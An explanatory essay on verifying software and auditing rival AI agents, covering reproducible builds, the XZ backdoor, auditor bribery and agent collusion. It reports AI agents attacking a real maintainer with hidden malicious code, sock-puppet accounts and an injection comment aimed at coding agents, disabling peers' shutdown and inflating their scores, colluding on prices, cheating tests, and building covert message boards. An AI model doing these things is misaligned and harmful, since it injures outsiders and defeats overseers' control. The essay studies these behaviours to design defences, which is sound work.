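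If the vendor, the reviewers and the clinic's agent all get the same fingerprint, the program came from the reviewed source, unless something corrupted all three builds in the same way. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of corrupting each builder. If the three are independent, the chance of corrupting all of them is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If all three rent their machines from one cloud company, the attacker could corrupt them all by breaking in there, and the chance is about 2%.

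A signature from the build system gives less protection, because an attacker who controls that system can sign too. Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm* describes an attack in spring 2026 that stole short-lived credentials from build systems and used them to give malicious updates valid certificates of origin.

### A compiler that everyone shares

Comparing builds can't expose a fault in a tool that all the builders use. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Someone could alter a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that handles logins. They could also make it add both changes whenever it compiles its own source code, and then delete the changes from that source. People reading the source would find nothing wrong, and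 everyone who compiled it with the altered compiler would get the same altered result, with matching fingerprints.

David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, worked out an answer that uses a second compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler. The result should behave as the suspect compiler is supposed to, although its bytes differ because the second compiler translates code in its own way.
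2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler.

Both should now be the output of the compiler described in the source compiling itself, so they should match exactly. If they do, the suspect compiler contains nothing that is not in its source. A mismatch calls for investigation, though it may have an innocent cause. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, using an Intel compiler as the second one.

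The second compiler can have flaws, as long as it lacks a trick aimed at the first one. A competitor's compiler is a good choice because two companies that share no code and don't like each other are unlikely to have planted the same trick. This is one of the few cases where rivalry already provides the independence that a check needs.

### Logs that everyone can see

A vendor could pass all these tests in public and still send one clinic a tampered version. Website operators faced a similar problem. Every secure site has a certificate, in which one of many certificate authorities vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued themselves certificates for Google's sites, and someone used them to spy on people in Iran.

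Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency to expose certificates that a domain's owner never requested. Certificate authorities submit each certificate to public logs, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that lack signed receipts from the logs. The logs are Merkle trees, so an operator can prove with a short list of hashes that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. Google can search the logs for certificates for its own domains that it never requested.

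A receipt is a log operator's promise to publish the certificate. An authority can still issue a bad certificate, and the site's owner has to check the logs to notice it. The method also fails if the victim and the owner are shown different lists from the same log. Observers therefore need to compare the fingerprints of the lists they have received, and Chrome requires receipts from logs with different operators.

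The vendor could log its releases in the same way. If the clinic's computers ran only programs whose fingerprints were in the log, the vendor would have to list a tampered version before the clinic could run it, and other customers could see the extra release. Google already runs such a log for packages in the Go programming language.

### What reviewers missed in XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in nearly every version of Linux, and for years one unpaid developer maintained it. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, which nobody has traced to real people, complained that the maintainer was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 released two versions with a backdoor that would have let its author take over many servers.

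Reviewers had little to find in the public source code. The malicious code was in files that looked like damaged test data, and the script that activated it was only in the packaged release, not in the shared repository where developers read each other's changes. Two honest parties who built the same Linux package from that release would have got the same backdoored program. Comparing the release with the repository could have helped, but packaged releases often contain extra generated files, so a difference would not have looked strange to a hurried reviewer.

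Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the XZ backdoor in March 2024 because logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. He was measuring the speed of a database and wasn't auditing XZ. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

Attackers still target maintainers. According to SecurityBrief, one group used deception to get into the account of a maintainer of axios, a popular JavaScript package, and added a malicious component. In July, an attacker sent 37 proposed changes to a project called AsyncAPI, nearly all of them for a fake charity page. Wiz (2026) found that one of the 37 exploited a badly configured automated process to steal a powerful access key. The attacker then published malicious versions of packages that together had over three million downloads a week. Unlike a tired volunteer,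 an agent could read all 37 proposals without losing attention, but it would have had to read the dangerous one before the automated process ran it.

### What AI systems find in other people's code

AI agents now find serious flaws in software that experts have studied for years. In 2024 Google's agent Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database, before the faulty version reached an official release. In 2025 Google reported that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about.

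In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software, through Project Glasswing. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities, but notes that other models might have found them too. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, similarly reports that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. It did find a real jump in the ability to exploit them, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

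Software suits this work because an agent can often prove its findings. If it reports that a certain input crashes the vendor's program, it can attach the input for anyone to try. A report of no flaws proves much less, because the agent may have missed one. A vendor that wanted a backdoor would probably disguise it as an ordinary mistake. If the clinic's agent found it, the clinic could have it fixed, but couldn't easily show that the vendor meant harm.

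Add-ons for AI agents are harder to check than ordinary programs because they often consist of written instructions and a little code, and the instructions may be the dangerous part. In early 2026, the security company Koi examined 2,857 add-ons in the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious. Many told the user to install supposedly necessary software that stole passwords. Reproducible builds don't protect against harmful instructions in a text file. Koi did the search with help from an OpenClaw agent, the same kind of agent that the malicious add-ons targeted.

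An audit of one version doesn't cover later versions. In 2025, Koi reported on an add-on that let agents send email. Its first fifteen versions were harmless, but the next contained a line of code that sent the developer a copy of every message.

### Reports that cost more to check than to write

Agents can also produce false findings with almost no effort. The maintainers of curl, a tool that moves data across the internet and runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that more than 15% of reports had once described real flaws, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people sent in plausible AI-written text. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

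If a maintainer needs two hours to check a report and 15% of reports describe real flaws, finding each real flaw takes about 13 hours of checking. If 5% do, it takes 40 hours.

AI tools have also helped curl. In autumn 2025, one researcher used them to send Stenberg's team a long list of problems, and dozens were real. The list was useful because the researcher checked the results and had a reputation to lose. A project could get some of the same effect by refusing any report that lacks a test it can run in isolation, or by asking strangers for a small deposit, refundable if the report was made in good faith. The clinic's vendor could reasonably ask the same of the clinic's agent, which gains from every fault it alleges.

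### An agent that attacked a project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what new AI models can do. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking exercise on a small artificial network, 122 times in all. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that the agents took against real people and organisations on the open internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

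In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to get into the network by permitted means, partly because the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended route. It concluded that a machine in the network would download software from a public project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It sent the project a real bug fix that concealed malicious code, and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of harm. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the model developers' safeguards against hacking. Even so, it described the margin in several cases as narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

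Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. During the attack, the model referred to the people it targeted as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model attacked because it believed this. They restarted it from a summary of its own work just before the attack, with no real internet access, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test. When asked directly, the model increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when left to continue the task, it attacked every time. When a further section told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 attempts.

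This makes interviewing a rival's agent a weak way to audit it. The clinic could ask the vendor's agent whether it would ever hide an outage, get a sensible answer, and learn little about what the agent would do if a sale depended on hiding one. Reading the agent's reasoning might not help either. The reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often invalid, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that such reasoning can make bad conduct look acceptable to a monitor.

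They also built 100 simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. The rates for the later Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were 0.3% and zero, but these models also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, so it is unclear how much they have improved. When Mythos 5 gave up, the reason was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. Obstacles set by a project or its host can therefore matter a good deal, even against an agent that ignores the rules.

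### What the maintainer's agent could have caught

An agent working for the maintainer would probably have caught the malicious code, because a stranger did. Gooding's account of the incident, *UK Cyber Test*, describes how a user noticed suspicious instructions, ran the code in an isolated environment, and warned the maintainer. A reviewing agent could do the same with every proposed change. But the attacker had written some of the code so that it would not run in the automated tests that projects normally use. An agent that checked only those test results would have seen nothing wrong. To catch this code, it would have had to install the software as an ordinary user does and watch whether it downloaded anything.

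The fake endorsements are a harder problem. After the warning, Mythos 5 used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the change and found it safe. It spaced out the comments from the two accounts so that they looked unrelated. The maintainer's agent could have noticed that both accounts were new, but many honest contributors also have new accounts. The agent would do better to ignore praise from strangers and count only evidence it can reproduce, such as a test that fails before the bug fix and passes after it.

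Mythos 5 also edited its earlier posts and rewrote the history of its code once people became suspicious. An agent that saved a copy of everything as it arrived would have had the originals.

An agent would have been in more danger than the human in one respect. Mythos 5 had hidden an instruction in a comment that did not appear on the web page but that coding agents could see in the underlying text. It told them to download and run a script. A careful design would have a program compare the page with the underlying text and flag anything hidden before any agent with useful permissions read it. Some models now resist such instructions well, including Mythos 5 itself, which Anthropic says had the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection.

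Malicious code has already compromised an automated checker. In a separate test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Gooding reports that the package ran on 15 real systems and stole credentials from a security company's automated scanner. An agent that runs untrusted code for the clinic should not have access to any passwords.

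Even with a perfect auditing agent, some of the maintainer's burden would remain, because the agent can supply the reasons for rejecting code but a person still has to deal with the consequences. Anthropic describes an earlier case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent responded by publishing a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

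### Who pays for an audit that everyone can use

When one user finds and reports a flaw in shared software, every user gains from the repair. Suppose a thorough check of the vendor's program costs $3,000 and would save each of 100 clinics $200 on average. Together they would gain $17,000 after paying for the check, but a single clinic that paid for it alone would lose $2,800, so each waits for another to go first. If 20 clinics split the bill at $150 each, they would each gain $50 on average, and the other 80 would benefit without paying.

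Competing vendors have a stronger motive, since publishing a flaw in a rival's product may win them customers, but that motive doesn't extend to components they use themselves. XZ Utils was such a component, and no vendor stood to gain sales by auditing it. In Project Glasswing, an AI company subsidises the search, but the company then decides which software to examine, and the clinic's scheduling program is unlikely to be a priority.

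When flaws are easier to find, the people who repair them also have more work. If an agent finds 300 real flaws and each takes four hours to fix and test, the maintainers have 1,200 hours of work, or 30 weeks for one person working full time. Mozilla has staff for this, but a clinic that audits software maintained by a volunteer may have to send a proposed repair with its report, and perhaps some money, for the audit to have any effect.

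### Do attackers gain as much?

Attackers can use the same tools as defenders and need only one flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. Whether better AI favours attackers depends on who searches first. Suppose a program has 50 flaws and a model can find 40 of them. If the vendor runs the model before release and fixes all 40, an attacker with the same model finds nothing, because the model misses the remaining ten. An attacker with a different model might find eight of those ten. Defenders therefore benefit from searching with every model that attackers are likely to have, and from spending about as much on each search as attackers would.

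Defenders also often have the source code, while attackers of commercial software usually have only the finished program. A repair protects every customer who installs it, but an attacker has to break into each customer's system separately.

Early access gives defenders a head start, but probably a short one. AISI estimated in 2026 that the best openly available models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. People can also get around the restrictions on closed models. Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos without permission, through a chain of breaches at other companies.

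Attackers probably gain most from old flaws. Once the vendor publishes a repair, an agent can compare the old and new versions, work out what was wrong and write an attack on anyone who has not updated. The jump in exploitation that Epoch AI found makes this step faster. If an agent takes one day to do this and the clinic installs updates on the first of each month, a repair published on the second leaves the clinic exposed for about four weeks. That clinic would gain more by updating every night than by paying for another audit.

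## When would rival agents collude instead of checking each other?

Agents collude when they coordinate, with or without an agreement, while someone is relying on them to compete with or check each other. A clinic that pays for an audit, for example, expects the auditing agent to report the faults it finds. The vendor would prefer that the agent stay silent, and silence may suit the agent too.

Bribery is the most obvious way to collude. Vendors can also learn, without communicating, that they both benefit from leaving each other alone. An auditing agent may miss a fault because it runs on the same model as the agent that caused it, or treat that agent leniently because it is another AI system. In these last two cases, the clinic doesn't hear about the fault even though nobody agreed to hide it.

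### Paying an auditor to stay silent

The standard economic model of such bribery is in Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), where an owner hires a supervisor to gather evidence about a worker. The supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it, and the worker can pay the supervisor to hide it. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for damaging evidence as the worker would pay to suppress it.

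Suppose the clinic's auditor has found a concealed outage, and exposure would cost the vendor $50,000 in refunds and lost customers. The vendor would pay up to $50,000 for silence. Secret payments usually lose some of their value on the way, because the two sides have to disguise them and can't go to court if one side breaks the deal. If a fifth disappears, the auditor receives at most

(1 − 0.2) × $50,000 = $40,000.

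The auditor therefore has to earn at least $40,000 for reporting the outage, which is more than the clinic pays for the software in a year. The reward is this large because it has to match what the vendor stands to lose, which may be far more than the outage cost the clinic. A hundred clinics could promise the reward together at $400 each. If auditors proved such a fault in 5% of audits, each clinic would pay an average of $20 per audit.

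A fine on the vendor could fund the reward, but a bigger fine also makes the vendor willing to pay more for silence. If exposure costs the vendor only the fine, the auditor's reward must be 80% of the fine to outbid a bribe. A 30% reward, the maximum for whistleblowers under the US False Claims Act, would be enough only if the bribe lost at least 70% of its value. Bribes to people may well lose that much, since anyone who knows about a bribe can later report it or ask for more. Bribes between companies that run agents might lose less. Reid and colleagues suggest using smart contracts, programs that carry out a payment automatically, to let agents make promises they can't break. Such a contract could also pay an auditor's operator if no fault was reported by a certain date.

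*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) adds a second auditor who costs more but does not take bribes. The owner may do best to send this auditor only some of the time, to check the first. Suppose the second auditor repeats a random 20% of audits and always finds the outage. The first auditor's silence is then worth only $40,000 to the vendor, and the auditor would receive at most $32,000 of that. If the first auditor also loses $60,000 whenever a repeat audit exposes its silence, its expected loss is $12,000, so a $20,000 reward for reporting is enough. But someone still has to find an auditor that the vendor can't bribe, a problem the clinic had hoped to avoid by using a rival.

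These rewards are safe only if the evidence is hard to forge. Otherwise, an auditor could fake an outage to collect $40,000, or demand money from an honest vendor by threatening to fake one.

The vendor may not need to bribe the auditor if it can buy the clinic's silence with a discount. A confidentiality clause is often legal, so the clinic would receive nearly all of the discount's value. The vendor could give the clinic two free years, worth up to $48,000 at the clinic's limit of $24,000 a year, and still lose less than if the outage became public.

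### What an AI agent might accept

Money can tempt the company that operates an auditing agent. The agent itself has no use for money, but it might accept something that helps it with its task. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested this in two games. In one of them, Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and say what they are, and only the next player may challenge the claim. An agent could accept a secret tool and share it with a partner if the partner also agreed. The tool was either a private channel or a set of hints to partners not to challenge each other, even when they suspected a bluff. An auditor that followed such hints would no longer check its partner's claims.

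Zeng and Rudzicz told the agents that each tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and did not penalize them for refusing it. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. But when the researchers described the same tools neutrally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern.

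One honest agent was enough to block a deal. GPT-4.1 always accepted the hints but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance.

These agents' only task was to win a game. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always took the private channel. An auditing agent with clear orders to report faults would have a reason to refuse that the players lacked. But the effect of neutral wording suggests that a vendor would disguise a bribe, perhaps by offering the clinic's agent a "shared workspace for resolving issues quickly" from which reports of outages never reach the clinic.

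### Sellers that never need to talk

Competing vendors may go easy on each other without any payment. Economists have studied this mostly through prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers, who each pay $1 to supply the product (treating the model's units as dollars). Competition would bring the price to $1.33, and a monopolist would charge $2.05. For each potential customer, a seller earns 8 cents a round at the competitive price and 20 cents at the monopoly price. A seller that cuts its price to $1.50 while the others stay at $2.05 earns 34 cents.

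The seller gains 14 cents from the cut in that round. But if the others respond by returning to the competitive price, the seller earns 12 cents less in every later round than if nobody had cut prices. After two such rounds, it has lost more than it gained. The sellers don't have to discuss this, because each can see the others' prices.

Assad and colleagues (2024), whose study Lee summarises, found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Reid and colleagues put the rise at roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations. The stations' software did not use language models, but Fish and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations with GPT-4. According to Lee, the GPT-4 agents were told to maximise long-run profit and quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. In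 their notes, the agents wrote about avoiding price wars.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what makes collusive pricing break down. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers' agents | Price above the competitive level |
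|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| One language model and one simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |

The choice of model also affects collusion. In Lee's experiments, four sellers running on a cheap Claude model captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Four Gemini sellers captured 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none of it, but only because they raised prices beyond the monopoly level and lost customers.

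Agents can also agree on prices openly. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices in a version of the vending-machine simulation with several machines.

Buyers pay for the collusion. If competition would have brought the price of the clinic's software down to $20,000 a year, a 22% increase costs the clinic an extra $4,400 annually. Reid and colleagues point out that a company whose agent colludes usually benefits, so it has little reason to look for collusion.

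Competing vendors could reach a similar truce over each other's faults. Suppose a vendor would win $14,000 of business by publishing a rival's outage, but would then lose $12,000 a year for as long as the rival retaliated by publishing the vendor's outages. If the vendor expects two years of retaliation, it does better to stay quiet. The experiments tested pricing, not auditing, so it is uncertain whether agents would learn this. But the pricing agents only needed to deal with each other repeatedly and see what their competitors did, and competing vendors can do both. The clinic and the vendor are less likely to reach such a truce through their agents, because they rarely deal with each other.

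### Two checkers with the same blind spot

A second auditor adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose each of two agents misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 4% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the share is

0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12.

Out of 100 faults, the second agent then catches eight of the 20 that the first missed, when it should have caught 16.

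Correlations of this size are realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they were from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

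Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, such as whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about as much as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

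The newest models share even more of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on which of two replies was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A clinic that uses one of these models to check a vendor's agent running on another may therefore get a less independent second opinion than the different brand names suggest.

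A dishonest vendor that knows which model the clinic's auditor uses could rent the same model and rewrite a misleading log until the model no longer flags it.

### Do agents protect each other?

An agent might also find a fault in another AI system and hide it. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. The researchers placed a model in a fictional company and asked it to grade another model's work or manage the files that contained the other model. Documents in the simulation described the two models' past dealings. If the first model did its job properly, the company would shut the other one down.

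*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports experiments in which AI models tried to keep other models from being shut down, though nothing in the prompts asked them to. They inflated the other model's scores, disabled shutdown mechanisms and copied its files to other servers. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Models also protected others that had been uncooperative, though less strongly. Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's files in up to 97% of trials. Some models graded honestly when they thought people were watching and inflated the scores when they thought nobody was. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and refused to do the task.

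There are good reasons to think such scenarios exaggerate the problem. Google DeepMind found that in earlier experiments, where models schemed to save themselves, the behaviour almost disappeared when prompts stopped stressing how important the goal was. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. That answers DeepMind's point, but an auditor would not usually know that a bad grade will mean deletion and have a history with the model it grades. The researchers don't know why the models acted this way. The models might have been playing a role they had picked up from stories.

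Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found that some models were much less loyal to their teammates. They gave teams of agents coding tasks that no program could pass without cheating, because one test contradicted the instructions. In some teams, a scripted teammate announced that it had cheated and added that "everyone does it". Nobody asked the other agents to report the cheating, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned it in 87% to 97% of their final reports, while the other five models did so in at most 20%.

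The low rates may have had causes other than those five models protecting the cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the teammate's message, so it had nothing to report, and all five models often cheated too. But the cheat's message did influence some agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time when the teammate said nothing, 98% after the teammate admitted cheating, and 45% after the teammate said it had reported the problem honestly. A vendor's agent might similarly persuade the clinic's agent that every vendor leaves night-time outages out of its uptime figure.

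*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that agents generally favour each other. Models were more lenient when rating actions they had just taken, but this bias was much weaker or absent when they rated other models' actions. Leniency may therefore depend on the context the auditor is given. The clinic can reduce the risk by not telling its auditor what will happen to the vendor's agent, and by removing any pleas from the files the auditor checks.

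### The agents that reached Hugging Face

Some agents have cooperated on a large scale without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in which copies of an unreleased model worked on separate hacking tasks. The copies were supposed to have no contact, but they could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages. During training in May 2026, an agent had left a note there asking others for a missing file, and agents gradually turned the server into a message board. OpenAI wiped the board in July when it rebuilt the server after an outage, but it did not yet understand the board's importance. Within days, agents had made a new one by writing messages in folder names.

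According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. They divided the work, with some searching for passwords and others for security flaws. When one agent asked the rest to wait while it prepared to copy a dataset, they did. Another paused because its task did not permit real harm to an outside company, and a third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

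No one prompted the agents to cooperate like this, but training probably encouraged it. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work and exchange messages, and believes the habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. OpenAI owned all the agents, and none had a principal who would lose if the others succeeded. The episode is therefore good evidence that agents can get around a barrier to communication, but weak evidence that the clinic's agent would help the vendor's. It still has some relevance to rivals, because some agents set aside their own tasks to work on whatever would help the group.

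Agents can also hide signals in their word choice or the timing of their bids, so even a complete record of their messages may not reveal that they are cooperating.

The investigation of the attack shows how hard it can be to keep an auditor separate from the agents it audits. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the outside researchers had too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. The researchers don't think that agent deceived them, but they can't confirm this.

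### Which remedies work?

Using models from different suppliers is the simplest remedy for collusion, but it often makes little difference. Lee found no significant difference in collusion between mixed-model and single-model markets. Adding Gemini sellers, which set the highest opening prices, made collusion worse. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Keppo and colleagues reduced collusion more by pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm, which could not follow the language model's pricing signals.

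When agents check for errors, using different types of model also seems to matter more than using models from different companies. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open-weight one, it was only 0.07. Suppose a leading model misses 8% of faults and an open-weight model misses 34%, roughly their error rates in those tests. Two leading models whose errors correlate at 0.56 would together miss 4.8% of faults. A leading model and an open-weight one would together miss only 3.6%, even though the open-weight model is much worse on its own. However, if the open-weight model also wrongly flagged 34% of honest records, someone would have to check many false alarms.

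Random assignment of auditors, which was part of the successful reform of pollution audits in Gujarat, makes bribery harder. If a vendor doesn't know which of 20 auditors it will get, it has to bribe all of them in advance. It can still approach the right one after the assignment, so the auditor's identity should stay secret until the report is in. Frequent rotation also stops a vendor from rewarding silence with next year's contract. But random assignment doesn't help with the blind spots that auditors share if they all run on the same model.

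Rewarding auditors for reporting helps only when they have something to report, such as a hidden log. Sellers that raise their prices without communicating leave no agreement to reveal. Telling agents that someone is watching may not make them report more. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, 31% of agents reported the cheat when they knew that a human auditor would read the team's chat, compared with 29% without the warning, a difference that could be due to chance.

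Instructing agents not to collude has had mixed results. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the agents' instructions did not. Keppo and colleagues found that instructions to avoid collusion did affect GPT-5-mini. The two experiments used different markets and models, so a ban may be worth including, but a marketplace shouldn't rely on it.

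Reading the agents' reasoning is not enough either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) studied nine models, and the one whose reasoning best matched how it set prices still kept them above the competitive level. A marketplace therefore has to look at the prices as well. Reid and colleagues suggest watching for prices that move together and suspending the agents involved. This can catch honest sellers, because vendors that rent servers from the same cloud company may all raise prices in the same week if it raises its charges. It can also punish the wrong seller. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did most to keep prices high but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which charged slightly less.

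The marketplace may also profit from the collusion it is supposed to detect. If it takes 5% of each sale, it earns $1,000 on a $20,000 contract and $1,220 on a $24,400 contract, so it gains from higher prices unless many buyers leave.

Pattern monitoring can also expose auditors who are lenient with a vendor. If other auditors find a fault in 30% of comparable audits, an honest auditor has less than a one in 1,000 chance of finding no faults in 20 audits in a row. A marketplace that watches 100 honest auditors would still have about an 8% chance of seeing such a record by luck, so it should repeat some of the audits before accusing anyone. The comparison also fails if every auditor misses the same faults. The marketplace would have to plant faults or measure the vendors' services directly to find those.

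## What must a trusted party still supply?

A trusted party must organise random assignment, repeat checks and planted faults, because neither the clinic nor the vendor can do that for both sides. The clinic also relies on outsiders for more basic things: a way to know who answers for the vendor's agent, records that the vendor can't rewrite, a judge, a penalty large enough to matter, and a right to see files that the vendor would rather keep private. Someone must also look out for the clinic's patients, because neither agent works for them.

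### Three tiers of governance

How much of this is available depends on the rules the two sides share. In their framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two of the agents.

| Tier | Example | Controls | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The clinic's purchasing agent passes an invoice to the clinic's accounts agent | Permissions, full logs, tests of the whole system | The clinic alone |
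| Federated governance | The clinic and the vendor deal on a marketplace whose terms bind both | Shared definitions, joint tests, signed logs, dispute rules, suspension | Each side for its own agent, and the marketplace for what passes between them |
| Open environments | The clinic's agent deals with an unknown vendor it found online | Limits on the clinic's own agent, voluntary identity and reputation standards | The clinic for its own agent, and nobody for the rest unless enough firms cooperate |

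Under federated rules, the firms sign an agreement, which might define downtime and name an arbitrator. The shared system then enforces the terms that software can, for instance by rejecting an uptime claim that arrives without a signed log. Many such arrangements are still incomplete. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, but in mid-2026 people still negotiated for the suppliers.

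Reid and colleagues advise firms in an open environment to treat every counterparty as possibly hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. A deal can also move into an open environment without anyone noticing. If the vendor's agent proposes moving the talks from the marketplace to its own channel, which it says is faster, and the clinic's agent agrees, the marketplace's logs and dispute rules may no longer cover them.

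Reid and colleagues' framework does not cover principals who break the agreed rules themselves, such as a vendor that falsifies its own log. This omission matters a great deal to the clinic. Many of the framework's controls guard against agents that misread instructions or drift into bad conduct. A determined vendor could get around some of these controls, such as a requirement that each firm monitor its own agent.

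### Who stands behind an agent

Nobody can penalize the vendor without first connecting the agent to it. Websites have a similar problem, which the nonprofit Let's Encrypt helps solve by issuing certificates for free. Reid and colleagues point out that technical standards for agents' credentials exist too, but that no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Companies that sell agents can vouch for their own, but an agent that someone runs on a home computer has nobody to vouch for it. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. That is roughly 88 agents each, so a hundred glowing reviews of the vendor could come from two people.

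Payment companies have made more progress, because they already know who holds each card and who runs each shop.

| Protocol | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), 2025 | The user signed a "mandate" for this purchase, or for any purchase that meets certain conditions | Whether the agent could have paid less |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, 2025 | The agent visiting a shop's website is one that Visa recognises, because it signs its requests with a registered key | Whether the agent's choices serve its user |
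| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, 2026 | A signed record links the cardholder, the instructions and the purchase | Whether the seller told the truth about the product |

These protocols help most when a buyer denies having authorised a purchase. They do little to test the vendor's four claims. If the clinic signs a mandate for up to $24,000, and its agent pays $24,000 for software it could have had for $21,000, every signature is still valid. A mandate could even hurt the clinic if the seller can read the limit in it.

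An agent's authority can also change during a negotiation. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that checks its spending limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days. Its principal meanwhile cuts the limit from $20,000 to $10,000, and the agent signs for more than the new limit. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent confirm its authority just before it signs, and that the marketplace add a waiting period in which the principal can cancel.

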